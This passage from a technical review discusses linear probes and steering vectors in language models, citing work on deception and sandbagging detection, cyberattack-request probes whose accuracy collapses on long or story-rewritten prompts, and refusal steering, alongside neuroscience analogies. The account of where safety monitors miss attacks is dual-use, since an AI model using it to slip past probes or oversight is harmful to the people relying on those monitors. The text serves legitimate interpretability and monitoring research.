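To select components without new labels, Yoo and Skapars showed GPT-5-mini the roleplay examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. GPT-5-mini described the contrast and rated how likely the component was to help detect deception elsewhere. One highly rated component separated denying or deflecting from giving details. Selecting components this way closed 78% of the gap to label-based selection on insider trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. All of these results come from one model and one training dataset, and they did not test whether the components affect the model's behavior.

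### Short training prompts and long real ones

A probe may also be run on much longer prompts in deployment than in training. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which they made by combining requests with enough source code to approach the model's limit of about a million tokens.

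| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights on tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights, long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average in a ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging fails because the harmless text dilutes the attack's score. If 100 attack tokens each score 5 and the others average 0, the prompt's score is 5 when it contains only the attack and about 0.0006 when it has 900,000 tokens. This shrinks δ. The covariance also shrinks, since averaging n independent tokens divides each variance by n, but the threshold set on short prompts does not change.

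Taking the highest score avoids dilution but makes long harmless prompts more likely to be flagged, because they have many more chances to exceed the threshold. For example, the largest of 10 independent standard normal scores averages about 1.5, while the largest of 90,000 averages about 4.4. This effect probably explains why the probe using the highest-scoring tokens flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts but only 0.3% of short ones. The ten-token window is a compromise that averages out some of the noise in individual scores without diluting a short attack much.

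Training on long prompts worked about as well as using the ten-token window but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither method handled the other changes in distribution. The probe with the window missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data to generalize broadly.

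### One general probe or several specialized ones

Training on many kinds of deception avoids depending on the quirks of one dataset, but the resulting probe may be worse on each kind. Suppose two kinds of deception differ from honesty by (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both features have variance 1 and no correlation within classes. With Gaussian classes, equally common, the error rates are:

| Readout | First kind | Second kind |
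| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 15.9% | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 50% | 15.9% |
| (1, 1) | 24.0% | 24.0% |

The general readout (1, 1) is the best choice if the kind of deception is unknown, but it loses about eight percentage points of accuracy on each kind. The general-decoder hypothesis describes the same loss of accuracy in the brain.

Experiments on language models are consistent with this. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that some truth directions work across many domains and others only in one, and that probes trained on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a single general probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108. Achieving the larger gain requires knowing the type of deception in advance. A monitor in ordinary use would have to infer the type from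 the same activations or run several probes at once, each with its own false alarms.

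## Which estimates work for intervention

A direction can separate refusals from answers almost perfectly and still have no effect when a researcher adds it to the model's activations. The effect depends on later layers, which the averages and covariances of recorded activations do not describe.

### The first-order effect of a steering vector

Let m(x) measure the behavior, for example the log-odds that the model refuses, as a function of the activation x at one layer and position. For a small vector v,

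m(x + v) ≈ m(x) + gᵀv

where g is the gradient of m. Each entry of g is the change in m per unit change in one coordinate, so g holds the weights with which the later layers read the activation. A vector perpendicular to g has no first-order effect, however well it separates the classes.

Neither δ nor Σ⁻¹δ estimates g. If someone retrained only the later layers, every activation at this layer would stay the same, and so would δ and Σ, but g could become almost anything.

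In the two-feature example with δ = (2, 1) and ρ = 0.6, a step of length 1 is (0.89, 0.45) along δ and (0.99, −0.14) along the discriminant. The table gives the change in behavior for three possible gradients:

| g | Step along δ | Step along Σ⁻¹δ | Step along g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | 1.34 | 0.85 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1) | 0.45 | −0.14 | 1.00 |

The discriminant is slightly better if the later layers read only the first feature, and much worse if they read both equally. If they read only the second feature, the discriminant moves the behavior in the wrong direction.

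δ does have one advantage. If m is linear and the class affects the behavior only through x, the average behavior of the two classes differs by exactly gᵀδ. The model refuses harmful requests more often, so gᵀδ must be positive whatever g is. In the table's three cases it is 2, 3 and 1. The discriminant has no such guarantee. This is probably a large part of why difference-of-means steering usually pushes behavior in the intended direction, although real models satisfy neither condition exactly. Later layers also read other token positions, for instance. The guarantee also says nothing about side effects, and δ may have large components that change other behaviors.

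With a language model, a researcher can compute g directly with one backward pass. But the gradient differs between prompts, and it approximates the effect of only small steps.

### Regressing behavior on activations

Nobody can run a backward pass through a brain, so neuroscientists have to estimate g from recordings or interventions. One option is to regress behavior on activity within a condition. Suppose that within a condition

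y = gᵀx + u

where y is the behavior and u is everything else that affects it. The covariance between x and y is then Σg + Cov(x, u), and the regression estimates

ĝ = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y) = g + Σ⁻¹Cov(x, u)

The regression recovers g if u is uncorrelated with x, the relationship is linear, and x varies in every direction. The average difference in x between refusals and answers within a condition is proportional to Cov(x, y). Even without hidden causes, it therefore estimates Σg up to scale, rather than g. Choice correlations measure the same pattern. Random token sampling after the activation adds to u, but it is independent of x, so it makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

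Hidden causes do bias it. Suppose g = (1, 0) in the two-feature example, so the later layers do not read the second feature at this position. They also read a signal h from an earlier token, which adds to the behavior and has a covariance of 0.5 with the second feature and 0 with the first. The regression then gives

ĝ = (1, 0) + Σ⁻¹(0, 0.5) = (0.53, 0.78)

so the larger weight goes to the feature that has no effect. According to the regression, a unit step along ĝ should change the behavior by 0.94, but it actually changes it by 0.56. More data would not help.

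This problem is hard to avoid in language models. The activation at the last prompt token varies only between prompts, and almost anything that differs between prompts also appears at earlier positions that later layers can read. Recording those positions too would remove the hidden cause but multiply the number of coordinates. A better solution is to add small random vectors to the activation and regress the change in behavior on them. Because the researcher chooses these vectors independently of u, the regression recovers g even with hidden causes.

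### Stimulating and silencing neurons

Neuroscientists have intervened in this way for decades, though with much less precise tools. In microstimulation, they pass a weak current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. The method suits the motion area MT because neighboring neurons there tend to respond most to the same direction of motion, so the current adds a signal close to a natural one.

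Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, applied this method to monkeys that judged the overall direction of a cloud of moving dots. As the review *Playing the electric light orchestra* explains, they combined the current with the visual stimulus so that the artificial signal would mix with the one from the eyes. With the current on, the monkeys more often chose the direction preferred by the stimulated neurons. Researchers can express such an effect as the change in motion strength that would have shifted the choices by the same amount.

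Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) combine this result with two others. Chemical lesions of MT impaired the monkeys' performance, and single MT neurons were sensitive enough to account for it. Together, the three results are much stronger evidence than choice probability, which is only slightly above chance in MT.

Activity in a brain area can strongly predict an animal's choices even when inactivating that area has no measurable effect on performance. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) and the middle temporal area (MT) while monkeys judged motion, then temporarily inactivated each area. LIP activity looked like a running total of the evidence, and its fluctuations strongly predicted the monkeys' choices. Yet inactivating LIP had no measurable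 effect on how well they judged motion, while inactivating MT severely impaired them. Ranking the two areas by how well their activity predicted choices would therefore have given the wrong order for the effects of inactivation.

LIP does affect some decisions. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* notes that when monkeys can look at either of two targets, silencing LIP makes them choose the target on the affected side less often. Hanks (2006) found that stimulating LIP during a motion task affected both the decisions and how long they took.

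Stimulation tests whether extra activity in an area can change a decision, while inactivation tests whether the animal can do the task without that area. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports that, across four monkeys and two tasks, deficits disappeared through compensation on two time scales. Because the brain may adapt in this way, finding no deficit after inactivation is weaker evidence against the area's involvement than it seems.

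A language model's weights stay fixed during an experiment, so it cannot relearn in this way. But other positions or components may carry the same information, and the difference between the two kinds of test still applies.

### Staying within natural activity

A current that drives every neuron near an electrode can produce a pattern of activity that never occurs naturally. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) argued that experimenters should prefer perturbations within the range of natural activity, because the response to an unnatural pattern may reveal little about how the circuit normally works. Optical methods make such perturbations more practical. Marshel and colleagues (2019) used light to activate individually chosen neurons in mouse visual cortex. When they activated neurons that shared an orientation preference, the mice responded as they had learned to respond to that orientation.

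Within-condition covariance provides a way to measure how unusual a step is:

√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

This divides the step's size along each principal direction of Σ by the standard deviation of activations along that direction. In the two-feature example, a step of length 1 along δ measures 0.90, and one along the discriminant measures 1.35. Dividing the earlier effects by these values gives:

| g | Effect per unit along δ | Effect per unit along Σ⁻¹δ |
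| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| (1, 1) | 1.49 | 0.63 |

For g = (1, 0), the discriminant had more effect per unit length, but δ has more effect relative to how unusual the step is. The most effective step by this second measure lies along Σg. If the later layers use the optimal readout of the class, so that g is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, then Σg is proportional to δ. The most effective step is then along δ, even though the model's own readout is along Σ⁻¹δ.

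### Fair random baselines

Researchers usually compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. If they sample the random vectors uniformly from all directions, the baseline is too weak.

Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates but vary in only 10 dimensions, equally in each, and g lies within those 10. A random unit vector drawn from all 4,096 dimensions has a typical (root-mean-square) effect of |g|/64, while one drawn from the 10 dimensions has a typical effect of |g|/√10, about 20 times as large. Any difference between two real activations also lies in those 10 dimensions, so a supposed refusal direction could easily beat a baseline of random vectors from all 4,096 dimensions even if it had nothing to do with refusal.

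A fairer baseline uses random vectors with covariance Σ, scaled to the length of the steering vector. A simple way to get one is to subtract one randomly chosen activation from another in the same class. Before scaling, the difference has covariance 2Σ, and it has no systematic connection with the property under study.

In 2024, Stefan Heimersheim compared the two baselines in GPT-2 small. He rotated an activation near the start of the network toward various targets, keeping its length constant, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Random directions drawn equally from all dimensions changed them much less than directions based on activations with a realistic average and covariance.

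Matching a random baseline's covariance to that of real activations may not be enough for a fair comparison. Heimersheim also found that rotating toward another real activation changed the output sooner than rotating toward a covariance-matched random one, but he later wrote that he was less confident in this result because further baseline effects might largely explain it.

### Activation plateaus and step size

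The same experiments revealed a problem for the first-order formula. When Heimersheim rotated a real activation toward random targets, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. The output began to change immediately when he started instead from an artificial activation with a realistic average and covariance.

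On a plateau, the gradient is close to zero, so gᵀv can badly underestimate the effect of a larger step. Plateaus may result from error correction. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere slightly, and the later layers may suppress small disturbances.

In follow-up experiments in 2026, differences of means for contrasts such as English against Mandarin text escaped the plateau at much smaller angles than random differences between real activations did. Most sparse autoencoder directions behaved like the random differences. In one model, steering toward Mandarin worked best at about 20°, where roughly 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin.

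Further experiments that year, on six model families, compared single directions with mixtures of two. Let a and b be the sizes of the steps along two directions, each as a fraction of the step that would leave the plateau alone. The researchers fitted the edge of the plateau with

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

With p = 2, a mixture works as well as a pure direction. With a larger p, the model responds more to the pure directions than to their mixtures. The average p was 2.42 for differences of means and between 2.03 and 2.05 for the random baselines. The effect is small, since an equal mixture needs a step only about 6% larger at 2.42 than at 2. Searching for directions with a high p also turned up many that did not otherwise behave like features.

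A step therefore has to be large enough to leave the plateau, but a very large one takes the activation outside its natural range. Within-condition covariance gives a scale for judging step size. In the two-feature example, adding δ once moves an average harmless activation to the harmful average, a distance of 1.84 within-class standard deviations. Adding it ten times moves the activation more than 18 standard deviations, and the response to a step that large could come from general disruption. A researcher should report the step in these units and test random vectors of the same size.

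### How reliably the average difference steers

The gradient varies between prompts, so the same vector can raise a behavior on one prompt and lower it on another. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and attitudes. For each set, they computed δ from 250 questions by comparing activations with the matching and non-matching answer filled in. They then added δ once on 500 other questions and measured the change in the model's preference for the matching answer.

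The average effect was positive, but about a third of the questions moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. If the effects within a dataset follow a bell curve, the average effect is only 0.43 standard deviations above zero when a third of the questions move the wrong way, compared with 1.9 when 3% do and zero when 50% do.

Datasets whose individual differences pointed in similar directions had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The effects were larger partly because averaging similar differences gives a longer vector, which steers more strongly. If all the differences have the same length and their average cosine with δ is c, then δ is c times as long as each difference, so δ is more than twice as long when c is 0.8 as when c is 0.3. Length cannot explain why fewer questions moved the wrong way, because it does not affect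 the sign of the first-order effect, gᵀv.

Agreement is also useful because a researcher can measure it before steering the model. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that vectors for the more steerable datasets stabilized with fewer examples. For most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs.

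Steering also worked better when the two classes were further apart along δ. The thesis repeated this comparison along the linear discriminant, where the classes separated completely even in the less steerable datasets. With 1,000 activations and 4,096 coordinates, complete separation on the training data is nearly guaranteed. Separation along δ and separation along the discriminant were not significantly correlated across the 36 datasets. Separation along a discriminant fitted to so few examples therefore does not reliably predict whether steering will work.

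All of these results come from one model and two-choice questions, so they may not apply to refusals in free text.

### Different directions with similar effects

The way prompts elicit a behavior can greatly change δ with little effect on how well it steers the model. Braun and colleagues also computed vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer. The cosines between vectors for the same behavior ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt type produced vectors that clearly steered better than the others.

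Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found something similar for refusal. They computed 11 directions as differences of means, each from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 benign ones. The reasons for declining included crime, hate speech, missing information and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

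They then added each direction while the model processed 200 test prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. With steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the benign ones, whichever direction they used. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. For example, the direction from requests that assume a body made the model stress that it is not human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

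The first-order formula explains how this can happen. Suppose each direction has length 1 and consists of a shared part of length 0.71 along g and a remainder perpendicular to g and to the other remainders. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, but all of them change the refusal score equally. Sparse autoencoder features support this explanation, since Joad and colleagues found a small core of features common to the different kinds of refusal and many others specific to one or a few. Son and colleagues also found evidence of a shared component using matched quadruples.

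Some of the shared component may come from the method. Ten of the 11 contrasts drew on the same pool of benign prompts, so their directions all include movement away from that pool's average.

The near-identical refusal rates are also less informative than they seem, because they were measured at steering strengths where the model refused almost everything. Two directions with quite different effects at low strength could both reach 100%. When Joad and colleagues tested weaker steering, they found broadly the same trade-off, although several directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. The direction from incomplete requests was an exception in the other models, raising refusals of harmful prompts to only 65% in Llama 3 8B and leaving them at 50% in Qwen 7B.

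None of these directions made the model better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones. Overall accuracy in Gemma stayed between 49% and 51.5%, compared with 50% before steering. A fixed vector can raise refusals selectively only if gᵀv is larger on harmful prompts than on benign ones, or if the benign prompts start far enough from the threshold.

### Fisher steering in a physics model

Selectivity is easier to measure when the output is a number. In *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) steered a small network that generates the products of particle collisions, including pairs of muons. When a pair comes from a Z boson, its combined mass tends to be close to 91 GeV (a unit physicists use for mass), so the data has a peak there. They aimed to move this peak in the generated data without changing pairs at other masses.

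They computed the gradient of each pair's log mass with respect to the activations, so they had g itself. Using these gradients, the first-order formula predicted that one unit of their steering vector would change the log of the peak's mass by 0.122, close to the measured 0.126. The peak moved between 62 and 131 GeV over the steering strengths they tried.

They built three unit-length directions from these gradients (after scaling each gradient to length 1). One was the difference between the average gradient of Z pairs and that of other pairs. Another was Fisher's discriminant for the same two groups. The third, their own choice, maximized the average squared response of Z pairs relative to that of all pairs. They compared the three at strengths that moved the peak by similar amounts:

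| Direction | Predicted shift per unit | Strength | Average change below 60 GeV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared response | 0.122 | −2 | 11% |
| Difference of means | 0.457 | −0.5 | 36% |
| Fisher | 0.062 | −4 | 72% |

The Fisher direction needed eight times the strength of the difference of means and disturbed the rest of the spectrum twice as much. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues explain that Fisher's criterion keeps the responses of other pairs close together but does not keep their average near zero, so they can all shift at once. With the difference of means, individual responses can be large but cancel in the average. Squaring the responses prevents both problems.

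This is evidence against using a discriminant for selective steering, but it doesn't test Σ⁻¹δ as probe researchers compute it, because the averages and covariances here are of gradients, not activations. The team also tried a difference of means and a linear probe computed from activations. Adding or removing these directions changed the generated data in ways with no clear physical meaning. They were trying to change how many Z pairs the network produced, not their mass, so the failure isn't directly comparable with the results in the table.

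### Restoring refusal with a matched difference

If the activation differences between matched prompts are enough to produce a refusal, adding them should restore a missing one. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-VL-27B in *Question, Then Affirm*. From 108 sets of matched prompts, they selected 13 harmful cases in which the model refused one wording but not another with the same meaning. For each case, they subtracted the accepted wording's activations from the refused wording's at layer 52, over the last 21 token positions. They then added this difference while the model processed the accepted wording, and it refused in 12 of the 13 cases.

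Adding a case's own difference makes the activations at those positions identical to the refused wording's, so a refusal was to be expected. The result shows that these positions at this layer carry most of what determines refusal in the selected cases, but not which part of the difference matters.

Xu and colleagues found that part by using a third wording of each message, which the model also accepted. They split each difference into a component along the line between the refused wording and this third one, and a perpendicular remainder. Adding the first component restored refusal in 11 of 13 cases, while adding the remainder or matched random vectors restored it in none. The first component's effect depended heavily on its overlap with an ordinary difference-of-means refusal direction. Without that overlap, it restored refusal in only one case.

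A deployed system would not have a matched refused prompt for each request. Xu and colleagues therefore averaged the 13 differences into one fixed correction and added it in 15 new cases with different subjects. It restored refusal in 11 of them, compared with at most 2 for random vectors of the same length. Averaging only the components that had worked well case by case restored refusal in 2. This may be because the components' directions varied too much between cases, or because their average was too short to have much effect.

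The fixed correction also made the model refuse 2 of 26 benign prompts that it had previously answered. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 45% to 92% for restored refusals and 1% to 25% for new over-refusals.
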